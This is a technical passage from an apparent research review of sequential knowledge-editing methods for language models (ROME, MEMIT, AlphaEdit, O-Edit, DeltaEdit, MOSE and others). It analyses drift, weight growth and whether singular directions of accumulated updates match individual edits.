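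A single oversized edit can dominate the leading singular component. In the earlier example of 100 edits with a shared output direction, no edit had a direction match. If one of those edits is made 20 times as strong as the others, the leading component has a singular value of 20.3. Its left vector has a cosine of 0.999 with the strong edit's output-side direction, and its right vector has a cosine of 0.98 with the input-side direction. The strong edit therefore has a nearly perfect direction match, while the other 99 remain mixed. Someone who inspected only the leading component would wrongly conclude that singular directions recover edits very well.

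The version of ROME that a study used therefore matters. The strong match in GPT2-XL does not depend on the error. When Youssef and colleagues repeated their test with r-ROME, deleting one component reversed 86.5% of the edits, compared with 87.1% for ROME. In GPT-J, the share was 25.5% with r-ROME and 32.3% with ROME. It is less clear whether the error affected the growth of the largest singular value under PRUNE. Ma and colleagues used a software package that integrates the released code of each method, so a disabling edit could explain why the value for ROME jumped from 15.6 to 57.6 between 100 and 200 edits. It could not explain the jump to 935 with MEMIT, whose formula has no such denominator.

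The error may also partly explain why ROME deteriorates after a few dozen edits in GPT-J, when leakage between random keys should still be small. The tests that showed this deterioration predate the correction. Gupta and colleagues edited 5,000 facts in GPT-J one after another and then tested all of them. The original software scored 57.5 on a combined measure of success, paraphrases and neighbouring facts, compared with 75.6 for p-ROME and 80.2 for r-ROME. With r-ROME, 98% of the edits still made the new answer more probable than the old one, compared with 62% for the original.

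Correcting the key, as r-ROME does, removes the sudden jumps, but the size of each new update still rises smoothly over a sequence of edits. Gupta and colleagues regard this growth, and the slow loss of performance that comes with it, as a limitation of ROME itself.

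## How does drift over a long sequence change the match?

Late in a long sequence, the update matrix that an editor applies for a fact differs from the stand-alone update, the one it would have applied to the unedited model. A singular component can therefore match one but not the other. Drift also changes the size of the updates, and in some runs the late ones become so large that the early ones no longer appear in the leading components.

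### What an applied update corrects

ROME computes each residual on the current weights, which already contain all earlier edits. Write Sₜ₋₁ for the accumulated update before step t, so that the current weights are W₀ + Sₜ₋₁. If keys and target values stay fixed, the output-side vector of the new edit is

aₜ = vₜ − (W₀ + Sₜ₋₁)kₜ = (vₜ − W₀kₜ) − Sₜ₋₁kₜ.

The bracket on the right is the output-side vector of the stand-alone update. The last term subtracts what all earlier edits leak into the key kₜ, so the applied update stores the new fact and also cancels that interference. The stand-alone and applied updates have the same input-side vector b.

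In an earlier example, C is diagonal (entries 4 and 1) and the keys are (4, 1) and (4, −1). The two input-side vectors are orthogonal, but the second key receives 60% of the first edit's output change. If the first edit has a = (5, 0) and the second would have a = (3, 3) on the unedited model, the second edit as applied has a = (3, 3) − 0.6 × (5, 0) = (0, 3). The applied updates are orthogonal on both sides and differ in strength, so each is exactly one singular component of the sum. However, the stand-alone version of the second edit has a cosine of only 0.71 with the left singular vector of its component.

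The stand-alone version can also fit better than the applied one. If the second edit has a = (0, 3) on the unedited model and its applied version has a = (−3, 3), the best product of cosines with any component of the sum is 0.75 for the stand-alone version and 0.55 for the applied one. But if the edits are linearly independent on both sides and every stand-alone update is exactly a component of the accumulated update, earlier edits cannot leak into later keys, so the two versions coincide and fit equally well.

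How far the sequential updates move from their stand-alone versions in a long run depends on the typical leakage factor p. Suppose target values are fixed, the stand-alone updates have length 1 and orthogonal output sides, and the leakage factors are independent and equally likely to be positive or negative. Each new update then has to cancel a little of every earlier one, which makes it longer, and longer updates leak more into later keys. The typical length at step t is (1 + p²) to the power (t − 1)/2.

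| Typical leakage p | Length at edit 100 | Cosine with stand-alone version | Length at edit 1,000 | Cosine with stand-alone version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0078 (random keys in GPT-J) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.03 | 0.97 |
| 0.05 | 1.13 | 0.88 | 3.5 | 0.29 |
| 0.1 | 1.64 | 0.61 | 144 | 0.01 |

With random keys, the gap stays small for a thousand edits. With leakage of 0.1, late updates consist almost entirely of repairs. Pairs of facts with the same key don't fit this model, because their updates cancel instead of compounding. None of the works in this section reports the cosine between applied and stand-alone updates. Running each edit on both the current model and the original is enough to measure it.

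### Target values that move

The fixed target value is a simplification. *Neuron-Level Sequential Editing for Large Language Models* (Jiang, Fang and colleagues, 2024) describes the target as h + δ, where h is the hidden state before the edit and δ is a change found by gradient descent. The search therefore starts from a hidden state that earlier edits have already altered. If it always found the same δ, the target would shift with the leakage, and the applied update would equal the stand-alone update and leave the interference uncorrected. Real edits presumably fall between this case and the fixed-target case.

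The search can also find a different δ because it runs on a model that earlier edits have changed. Even when ROME edits a single layer, every token passes through the edited matrix, and attention in later layers uses the altered outputs.

Jiang, Fang and colleagues observed that computing targets on the edited model leads to severe degradation over many rounds, and that computing them on the original weights prevents it. Their editor, NSE, therefore restores the original matrices to search for targets and uses the edited ones for everything else. This removes the drift in the target, but NSE measures the residual on the edited weights, so the applied update still differs from the stand-alone one by the leakage term.

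### Keys that move

The keys stay the same in single-layer ROME, but in MEMIT only those at the lowest edited layer do. In Llama 3 8B, for example, accumulated edits to layer 4 change the subject's hidden state and therefore its keys at layers 5 to 8. Attention also carries over changes from the preceding words. The key covariance C becomes outdated in these upper layers too, because it describes keys from the original model.

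A moving key can weaken an edit's functional match without changing its direction match. Let C be diagonal with entries 100 and 1, and let ROME edit the key (10, 1), which gives b = (0.05, 0.5). If later changes in lower layers move this key to (10, 0), the old and new keys have a cosine of 0.995, but bᵀk falls from 1 to 0.5, so the layer returns only half of the edit's output change. The matrix still contains the same update, and if that update was a singular component before, it still is.

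### The same edits in a sequence and in a batch

Drift would matter less if a sequence of edits led to the same weights as one large batch. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit*, derive a rule that achieves this for MEMIT. Let Aₜ be C plus the sum of kkᵀ over the first t edited keys. Their rule, with both of its weighting constants set to 1, rearranges to

Wₜ = Wₜ₋₁ + (vₜ − Wₜ₋₁kₜ)kₜᵀAₜ⁻¹.

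The residual again refers to the current weights. After T steps, the sum of these applied updates equals the batch update, which is the sum of

(vₜ − W₀kₜ)kₜᵀA_T⁻¹

over all edits. Here every residual refers to the original weights, and every input-side vector takes all T keys into account.

Because matrix factorisation is not unique, the same accumulated update can be written as the sum of the applied updates or as the sum of the batch terms. Both are natural lists of the edits, but only the applied updates depend on the order in which the edits arrived.

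The equality holds only if the keys and target values are fixed. Liu and colleagues write the same rule for existing editors that protect earlier keys, but with the residual vₜ − W₀kₜ. This is equivalent to using a target value that changes with the model's current output. These editors don't remove the leakage, and their result is no longer the batch solution.

On CounterFact facts in Llama 3 8B Instruct, Liu and colleagues found that editing success and general language ability both declined sharply after 2,000 sequential edits with either MEMIT or AlphaEdit, while batch editing still worked with 10,000. The keys on the unedited model overlap equally in sequential and batch editing, so overlap alone cannot explain the failure. Part of the explanation for MEMIT is that its original formula does not account for the keys of earlier batches. AlphaEdit does account for them and still fails,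 which suggests that shifts in the keys and target values also contribute.

### How the weights grow

Liu and colleagues also prove upper bounds on the size of the edited matrix. The bound grows linearly with the number of edits for ROME and the original MEMIT, grows logarithmically for editors that protect earlier keys, and stays constant for their own batch-equivalent rule. The proofs assume that residuals never exceed a fixed length.

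Measurements by Li and Chu suggest that this assumption hides the main problem. They edited Llama 2 7B continuously and recorded the norm of the edited weights.

| Edits | ROME | MEMIT |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 117.1 | 116.6 |
| 10 | 118.3 | 116.9 |
| 50 | 142.6 | 118.3 |
| 100 | 269.5 | 121.7 |
| 500 | – | 6,307 |
| 1,000 | – | 9,291 |

The MEMIT norm rises by 5 over the first 100 edits and by more than 6,000 over the next 400. A linear bound can hold for the whole run only if its constant is large enough to cover the huge updates in the middle, which makes the bound very loose for the first 100 edits.

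By the triangle inequality, the accumulated update has a norm of at most 238 after 100 MEMIT edits and at least 6,190 after 500, so the first 100 edits together make up at most 4% of the size of the later sum. The leading components of that sum come almost entirely from later edits and contain next to nothing about the first 100 facts. Each large component does not necessarily belong to one late edit, since the late edits may share directions.

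The growth is also concentrated in a few entries. The largest weight rises from 0.70 to 152 by edit 500. If the weights had the same norm but followed a bell curve, the largest would be about 5. Li and Chu describe the updates as sparse. These numbers support that description better than trimming experiments do, but only for a matrix that has grown far beyond its normal size.

### What happens to the pretrained directions

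*Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse* (Zhang et al.) is the closest study to this question because it tracks singular vectors over a long sequence of edits. But it compares the edited matrix with the original weights, not the accumulated update with the individual edits.

Their measure, singular vector similarity, takes a leading singular vector of the edited matrix and computes its cosine with every singular vector of the original matrix. If editing has not moved the vector, one of these cosines is 1 and the others are 0. If the largest cosine is small, the vector no longer resembles any single pretrained direction.

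They first used MEMIT to make 2,000 CounterFact edits to Llama 3 8B, in 20 rounds of 100. Editing success and general ability held up for about ten rounds but had almost completely collapsed by round 20. By then the leading singular vectors were nearly orthogonal to all the original ones.

AlphaEdit lasted longer, but its scores on GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tests, also collapsed after about 8,000 edits. Over 10,000 edits in 100 rounds, the largest cosine fell gradually and ended below 0.3, so no single pretrained direction accounted for more than 9% of the vector's squared length. The final cosine was still far above chance, since a random vector's largest cosine with the 4,096 original right singular vectors would be about 0.03.

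Zhang and colleagues conclude that editing fails because it progressively corrupts the leading pretrained directions. Two further experiments on the unedited model suggest that these directions matter. When they rebuilt the matrices from only the leading components that make up 5% of the sum of singular values, the model kept about 63% of its performance on four GLUE tasks. Noise in the leading directions also did far more damage than noise of the same total size in the trailing ones. But a leading group contains fewer directions than a trailing group with the same share of the sum, so the noise in the leading group was stronger along each direction.

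Similarity can be low even if the pretrained directions have not rotated. Suppose an edit is much stronger than every original component and orthogonal to all of them. It becomes the first component of the edited matrix and moves each original component down one place without changing it. The new first vector then has a similarity of 0 with every original vector, although all of them are still present. Something like this probably happens after one ROME edit in GPT2-XL, where the update nearly coincides with the first component and the model remains usable. Low similarity can therefore occur whether the leading component matches one edit's direction perfectly or blends hundreds of edits.

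### Protecting the leading directions

The remedy that Zhang and colleagues propose, REVIVE, removes from every update the parts that touch the leading pretrained directions. If the columns of Uₖ and Vₖ are the k leading left and right singular vectors, the update Δ becomes

(I − UₖUₖᵀ) Δ (I − VₖVₖᵀ).

The main experiments use the smallest k for which the protected components make up at least 10% of the sum of singular values. A rank-one update stays rank-one or becomes zero, but both of its edit directions change, so even the first applied update differs from the one MEMIT alone would have made.

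After 10,000 edits to Llama 3, REVIVE raised the share of successful edits on CounterFact from 62% to 96% with MEMIT and from 62% to 99% with AlphaEdit. The models edited with REVIVE kept 86% of their original performance, averaged over the GLUE tasks, while MEMIT without REVIVE was near zero after 3,000 edits.

The largest similarity stayed at 1 throughout the protected MEMIT run. This follows largely from the algebra, although Zhang and colleagues present it as evidence that the protection works. An update orthogonal to the leading components on both sides leaves them as exact singular components of the edited matrix, and they remain the largest as long as the update is small enough.

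The effect on the model is a better test, but its explanation is less certain because REVIVE also keeps the updates small. In layer 3 of GPT-J, 10,000 MEMIT edits raised the norm of the weights from 106 to 20,947, compared with 163 under REVIVE, so the accumulated update was at least 77 times smaller with REVIVE. The model may have kept its abilities because the leading directions were intact, or because the updates stayed too small to do harm. Removing an equally large set of other directions from each update would help separate these explanations, but the reported experiments include no such control.

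It is unclear whether REVIVE makes the edits easier to identify. It confines them to the unprotected directions, where they can still overlap. It also prevents runaway growth, which could make a few edits stand out. The remaining updates are probably closer in strength, and so more likely to mix.

### When early edits help later ones

*More Edits, More Stable* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that each edit can be easier than the last, despite drift, for editors that use what the paper calls lifelong normalisation. These editors, such as UltraEdit and RLEdit, do not search for a target value. For each fact, they compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the output of W, which indicates how that output should change. They then subtract the average gradient over all edits so far and divide each coordinate by its standard deviation. UltraEdit turns the result into an update by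 ridge regression, a least-squares fit with a penalty on large weights, while RLEdit first passes it through a trained network.

To test the effect of early edits, Ma, Chen and colleagues ran UltraEdit and RLEdit on Llama 3 8B Instruct with 20,000 edits in 200 steps, then compared this with a run that made only the second half of the edits. These later edits worked better when the earlier edits came first.

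Ma, Chen and colleagues attribute this to the editor's running estimate of the average gradient. Early on, the estimate is based on few examples, so part of the average gradient remains in every update and pushes the model in the same direction each time. As the estimate improves, this shared part shrinks. Their proof assumes that the distribution of gradients changes less and less as editing continues. They cannot observe the true distribution, but their running estimates do change less over time.

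Subtracting the average gradient removes the kind of shared direction that made the leading component a blend of 100 edits in the earlier example, so later updates should contain less of it. Under lifelong normalisation, each update also depends on earlier edits through the running averages, so it would differ from the update computed for the same edit alone even if the weights had not changed.

The size of the benefit is easier to judge from StableEdit, a version of UltraEdit that makes some preliminary edits before the main sequence. On Mistral 7B with about 17,000 edits from the WikiBigEdit dataset, the success rate was 78.9% with this warm-up and 77.0% without it. On two other datasets, replacing the warm-up facts with unrelated medical ones changed scores by only 0.43 points on average. The warm-up therefore seems to help mainly by giving the editor usable averages, and its facts don't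 need to resemble those in the main sequence.

Removing the normalisation from StableEdit lowered success to 39.13%, almost the same as the unedited model's 39.14%. Ma, Chen and colleagues call this a dramatic collapse, but without normalisation StableEdit apparently wrote almost nothing into the weights, so this comparison does not show drift damaging a model.

They also measured the cosine between consecutive updates in GPT-J, with each matrix flattened into a vector. It stayed close to 0 with normalisation and moved far from 0 without it. For two rank-one updates, this cosine is the product of the output-side and input-side cosines, so it is 0 if the updates are orthogonal on either side. As the two-edit examples showed, edits of equal strength can still mix completely when only one side is orthogonal. Each update here also combines 100 facts, and the 20,000 edits in total far outnumber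 the singular components.

Stability does not improve on every measure as the sequence gets longer. StableEdit's success rate on WikiBigEdit with Llama 3 was 81.2% after about 17,000 edits and 72.4% after 500,000, while its score for unrelated facts rose from 45.2% to 53.8%. The comparison is rough because the two runs cover different numbers of facts, but it suggests that the editor loses some edits even as it gets better at preserving unrelated facts.

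ROME and the original MEMIT keep no running averages, so they have no obvious counterpart to the improvement. When Ma, Chen and colleagues compared the methods on Llama 3 using 20,000 edits from the question-answering dataset ZsRE, MEMIT ended with a success rate of 0.14%, compared with 90% for UltraEdit.

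## Can an editing method keep edits in separate directions?

Several editing methods make each new edit orthogonal to earlier ones so that edits interfere less. For singular directions to match individual edits, the edits must be orthogonal on both the output and the input side, and most of these methods control only one side. DeltaEdit, from 2026, comes closest to controlling both, but its developers did not check whether singular components of the accumulated update match the edits.

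### Orthogonal outputs

In ROME and MEMIT, training determines only the target value, while the subject and the model determine the key. O-Edit, by Cai and Cao, therefore works on the output-side vector a = v\* − Wk. During the search for v\*, it penalizes overlap between a and the directions used by earlier edits. A second penalty applies to overlap with the main directions of a gradient computed on Wikipedia text, which stands in for the model's existing knowledge. The published formula averages signed cosines, so positive and negative overlaps could cancel unless the code takes absolute values.

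O-Edit+ is a stricter version that keeps the search unchanged and corrects the finished update. It subtracts from a the part that lies in the span of earlier output-side vectors, so the new a is orthogonal to all of them.

Orthogonal outputs alone do not make the singular directions match individual edits. If two edits have equal strength and their inputs overlap at all, each left singular vector is an equal mix of their two output directions. With strengths of 2 and 1 and an input cosine of 0.1, the left singular vectors are only 3.8 degrees from the edits' output directions, but O-Edit doesn't control edit strengths. Two ROME edits to the same subject merge into a single component even if O-Edit+ has made their outputs exactly orthogonal.

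O-Edit+ also changes how edits drift. Let Π be the projection onto the span of earlier outputs and S the accumulated update so far. Everything that S adds to an output lies in that span, so for a fixed target value

(I − Π)(v\* − W₀k − Sk) = (I − Π)(v\* − W₀k).

The update no longer contains the term −Sk, which cancels the leakage from earlier edits in an ordinary sequential edit, so these corrections can't build up in late updates. Cai and Cao's measurements are consistent with this. Each edit's own output change grew over a run of 1,500 MEMIT edits but stayed small with O-Edit and O-Edit+. Without the term, however, the layer no longer returns the target value exactly.

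This is a serious drawback for re-editing. Suppose the first edit changes the output by (1, 0), and a later ROME edit to the same fact should replace that change with (0, 1). The second update would have to add (−1, 1), but O-Edit+ deletes the first coordinate because an earlier edit has used it. The total change is then (1, 1), with the old target value still fully present. CounterFact runs normally edit each fact once, so they would not reveal this problem.

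Cai and Cao tested both versions on CounterFact, making edits one at a time. The table shows the share of edits that still produced the new answer after 1,500 edits.

| Model and base method | Base method alone | With O-Edit | With O-Edit+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, ROME | 27% | 37% | 41% |
| Mistral-7B, MEMIT | 19% | 51% | 61% |
| Llama 3 8B, ROME | 47% | 83% | 87% |
| Llama 3 8B, MEMIT | 18% | 55% | 79% |

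Orthogonal edits also make the accumulated update smaller, which alone could explain the improvement. Cai and Cao ran a control for this, which was missing for REVIVE. They shrank the MEMIT updates in Mistral-7B in four other ways, such as scaling them down or removing randomly chosen directions, until the accumulated update was about as large as with O-Edit+. After 1,500 edits, its norm was between 355 and 367 in all five cases, compared with 681 for plain MEMIT. O-Edit+ kept 61% of the edits while the four alternatives kept 18% to 22%, so it clearly matters which directions the method removes.

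Most of the benefit comes from separating the edits from each other. On Mistral-7B with MEMIT, removing only the directions of earlier edits gave 55% success, and removing only the text gradient's directions gave 44%.

The method can keep only a limited number of edits in separate directions. In this setting, each Mistral edit blocks three more output directions, one for the edit and two for the text gradient. The output side has 4,096 dimensions, so if each new edit had to be exactly orthogonal to every blocked direction, none would be left after about 1,365 edits. The run could continue to 1,500 because Cai and Cao's formula is exact for the earlier edits but only approximate for the text gradient. Without the text gradient, the limit would be 4,096 edits.

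Cai and Cao report the norm of the accumulated update but not its spectrum. They compared 50 single updates and found that the updates overlapped considerably under MEMIT, less under O-Edit and not at all under O-Edit+. This confirms that O-Edit+'s outputs are orthogonal, but it does not show which components their sum has.

### Orthogonal inputs

Cai and Cao write that their projection leaves the network's output for earlier edits unchanged, but orthogonal outputs cannot guarantee this. A new edit changes the output for an old key by the new edit's leakage factor times its a. If a is orthogonal to the old edit's output change, the output for the old key still changes, but in a new direction. To prevent this, the new input-side vector has to be orthogonal to the old key.

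Knowledge Decoupling Editing (KDE), introduced by Xu, Lan and colleagues (2025) in *Knowledge Decoupling via Orthogonal Projection for Lifelong Editing of Large Language Models*, works on the input side. It copies the matrix W in one layer and trains only the copy, by gradient descent. A switch sends queries about edited facts to the copy and all others to the original. For an input x, the gradient has the form δxᵀ, where δ is the error at the output, so the rows of every update lie in the span of the inputs.

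After each edit, KDE decomposes the edit's inputs and stores their leading singular vectors. For the next edit, it removes the gradient's components along the stored vectors. The new update then maps the stored part of the old inputs to zero, and its input directions are orthogonal to those of earlier updates, except for any part of the old inputs that the stored vectors don't capture.

The output sides can still overlap, the opposite of O-Edit's case, so KDE does not ensure that singular directions match individual edits either. KDE's accumulated update is also not a sum of ROME or MEMIT updates, because the copy changes through many small gradient steps.

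After 1,000 edits from ZsRE with KDE, Llama 2 7B answered 95% of the edited questions correctly and GPT-J answered 98%. The figures were 77% and 70% with WISE, an earlier method that also edits a copy, and 1% and 3% with ROME. WISE is the fairer comparison, but KDE also changes the training schedule, so the projection may not account for the whole difference.

AlphaEdit gets part of the way to orthogonal inputs through its penalty for disturbing earlier edits. For a single new edit, this makes the input-side vector proportional to

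(I + PKₚKₚᵀP)⁻¹Pk,

where P is its projection and Kₚ holds the earlier keys. With one earlier key, the inverse divides the component along that key by 1 + n, where n is the squared length of the earlier key after projection. AlphaEdit has no C in its formula, so the earlier edit's input-side vector points along the same projected key. Reducing leakage into earlier keys therefore also makes the input-side vectors more orthogonal to each other.

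How orthogonal the input-side vectors become depends on n. If two projected keys are equally long and have a cosine of 0.5, the cosine between their input-side vectors falls to 0.06 with n = 9, but only to 0.46 with n = 0.1. Two facts with identical keys always get parallel input-side vectors, because the formula shortens the second vector without changing its direction.

*On the Superimposed Noise Accumulation Problem in Sequential Knowledge Editing* (Cao, Cai and colleagues, 2026) found that the average leakage factor in GPT2-XL was much smaller for AlphaEdit than for MEMIT. This fits the algebra, but this average is also signed, so positive and negative leakage could cancel out. The paper does not report how long the projected keys are.

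### Both sides at once

Cao and colleagues split each update into an influence vector α and an activation vector β, which are the output-side vector a and the input-side vector b under other names. For each edit e, they then measure the superimposed noise,

noiseₑ = ‖Skₑ‖² − ‖Δₑkₑ‖²,

where S is the accumulated update and Δₑ is the edit's own update. If edits didn't interfere, the noise would be zero. Written out, it is a sum of terms

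(kₑᵀβᵢ)(αᵢᵀαⱼ)(βⱼᵀkₑ)

over all pairs of edits i and j except the pair in which both are e. A term is large if the key activates the wrong edits and those edits push the output in similar directions. For example, if 100 other edits each leak a vector of length 0.1 into the output, the total has length 10 if the vectors all point the same way and only 1 if they are orthogonal. Orthogonal outputs therefore limit how leakage adds up, but they do not stop it.

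The measure compares lengths and ignores directions, so it can be misleading. If an edit's own change is (1, 0) and the leakage from other edits is (−1, 0), the leakage cancels the edit, yet the edit's noise is −1, lower than for an undisturbed edit. An edit that has corrected earlier leakage can also have nonzero noise even though it returns exactly its target value.

In GPT2-XL and Llama 3 8B, editing success declined as the average noise rose and dropped sharply once the noise passed a certain level. Noise and editing success both change with the number of edits, so this correlation alone does not show that noise causes the failures. DeltaEdit provides better evidence because it reduces the overlap between influence vectors.

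DeltaEdit takes β from AlphaEdit and constrains α while training it. Before each edit, it applies the accumulated update to the new key. If the squared length of the result is unusually large compared with a running average, then after every training step DeltaEdit removes α's components along the output directions of earlier edits. Training can therefore find an α that works without those directions, whereas O-Edit+ removes them from a finished update.

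| Method, after 3,000 CounterFact edits | GPT2-XL, edited prompts | Llama 3 8B, edited prompts | Llama 3 8B, unrelated facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| MEMIT | 25.7% | 0% | 0% |
| AlphaEdit | 85.9% | 77.1% | 17.6% |
| DeltaEdit | 93.8% | 93.9% | 34.2% |

These scores count an answer only if it is the model's most probable output. On ZsRE, Llama 3 improved only from 94.5% to 94.9%. Cao and colleagues attribute this small gain to the answers in ZsRE, which are less similar to each other than those in CounterFact, where many edits insert a language or a city. If so, shared output directions are a problem in CounterFact runs, as the relation classifier's results also suggested. In GPT2-XL, however, DeltaEdit prevented much of the decline while reducing the noise only modestly, so the noise score does not measure all of the projection's effects.

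AlphaEdit's β vectors may be nearly orthogonal, and DeltaEdit also makes the α vectors orthogonal, so some of DeltaEdit's updates could be close to singular components of their sum. However, edits below the noise threshold aren't projected, so their outputs can overlap with those of earlier edits. DeltaEdit also blocks at most three quarters of the output dimensions, or 1,200 in GPT2-XL and 3,072 in Llama 3. The run of 3,000 edits far exceeds the GPT2-XL limit but stays within the Llama 3 limit. Even nearly orthogonal edits mix if their strengths are too close, and no method here is designed to prevent that.

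Llama 3 with DeltaEdit would therefore be a good place to look for singular directions that match individual edits. Cao and colleagues use the singular value decomposition to find the blocked directions, but they report only editing success, noise and changes in the model's hidden states. They do not give the singular values of the summed edits or compare the sum's singular directions with the individual edits.

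### When strict orthogonality costs too much

Every orthogonal edit leaves fewer directions for the next one. In *Relaxing the Constraints*, Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026) argue that over long sequences of edits, strict projection removes too much of each new edit, so edits work less well on reworded prompts. Their method, DipEdit, adds a softer projection to AlphaEdit.

DipEdit stores basis vectors for the representations of earlier edits and ranks the vectors by how much those edits used them. It removes the new gradient's components along the top-ranked vectors completely and those along the other vectors partially, with the removed share falling steadily with rank. In GPT2-XL, removal is complete for the top half of the vectors and falls to 50% for the last. The stored vectors for GPT2-XL have 1,600 entries, which is the length of the target value, not the key. The projection therefore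 seems to act on the output side, although Chen and colleagues derive it from input representations.

To test their objection, they compared this soft projection with a strict one after 2,000 CounterFact edits, made in rounds of 100. KDE's code was not public, so they built the strict version within their own method.

| Model and projection | Edited prompts | Paraphrases | Neighbouring facts | Combined score |
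|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, strict | 97.10 | 90.02 | 75.30 | 86.49 |
| Llama 3 8B, soft | 98.95 | 93.05 | 74.12 | 87.35 |
| GPT-J, strict | 99.55 | 93.62 | 78.85 | 89.80 |
| GPT-J, soft | 99.85 | 96.05 | 78.43 | 90.43 |
| GPT2-XL, strict | 99.55 | 93.04 | 69.97 | 85.51 |
| GPT2-XL, soft | 99.70 | 94.38 | 69.78 | 85.82 |

Strict projection scores only one to three points lower than soft projection on paraphrases, and it protects neighbouring facts slightly better. It still beats AlphaEdit, which has combined scores of 84.61, 89.16 and 83.90 on the three models. Part of that lead could come from the more varied prompts DipEdit uses in training, but strict projection scored 85.40 on GPT2-XL even without them.

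The table covers only one sequence length, so it does not show that strict projection does more harm as the number of edits grows. Chen and colleagues also ran 5,000 and 10,000 edits on GPT2-XL, where DipEdit's lead over AlphaEdit on CounterFact rose from 3.7 to 5.9 points. But those runs did not include strict projection, so they do not test the objection.

DipEdit adds a vector only if the existing ones cover less than 70% of a new fact's squared size. In GPT2-XL, it stored 98 vectors for 100 edits, 494 for 1,000 and 625 for 2,000, so only about one in eight facts in the second thousand met this condition. With random facts, it would have kept adding vectors until they filled about 1,120 of the 1,600 dimensions. Real facts evidently share many directions, and strict projection removes a large part of a new edit long before it runs out of dimensions.

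The soft projection is designed to leave some of the shared directions in each edit. This may help the edit work on reworded prompts, but it also makes the singular components more likely to mix edits and less likely to match individual ones.

### Rotating the weights

All the methods so far add matrices to W. *Multiplicative Orthogonal Sequential Editing for Language Models* (Xu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) introduced MOSE, which instead multiplies W from the left by an orthogonal matrix R. This rotates or reflects the outputs without changing their lengths or the angles between them. MOSE chooses the R that best keeps the outputs for ordinary keys where they are while moving the outputs for the edited keys towards their target values.

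After T edits, the weights are R_T…R₂R₁W₀, and the accumulated update is

(R_T…R₂R₁ − I)W₀.

We can still write the total change as a sum of the changes at each step, but each change depends on all the rotations before it, so the decomposition has no independent additions to recover. Applying the rotations in a different order also generally gives a different result. A single edit is not rank-one either, because even a rotation within one plane changes two output directions.

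The singular value decomposition of the edited matrix also reveals less about the edits than it does after ROME or MEMIT. If the original weights decompose as UΣVᵀ, the rotated weights decompose as (RU)ΣVᵀ. The rotation changes only the left singular vectors and leaves the singular values and right singular vectors unchanged. A search for an unusually strong component would therefore find none created by the edits, however many the matrix contains.

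Xu and colleagues argue that this stability is what preserves the model. They report that MOSE improved sequential editing by 12.08% over existing methods and retained 95.73% of general ability, in tests on Llama 3 8B, Llama 2 13B and Qwen2.5-7B. In a separate test, they multiplied the weights by random orthogonal matrices and showed that the norm and condition number stayed constant. But this would also scramble the layer's outputs, so keeping those two numbers constant cannot be enough to preserve knowledge. Much of the preservation must come from the part of the objective that keeps ordinary outputs from changing.

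The same property limits what MOSE can store. Rotation preserves an output's length, so the layer cannot return a target value longer or shorter than the old output. Rotation also preserves the angles between outputs, so two subjects with nearly identical original outputs cannot receive very different new ones.
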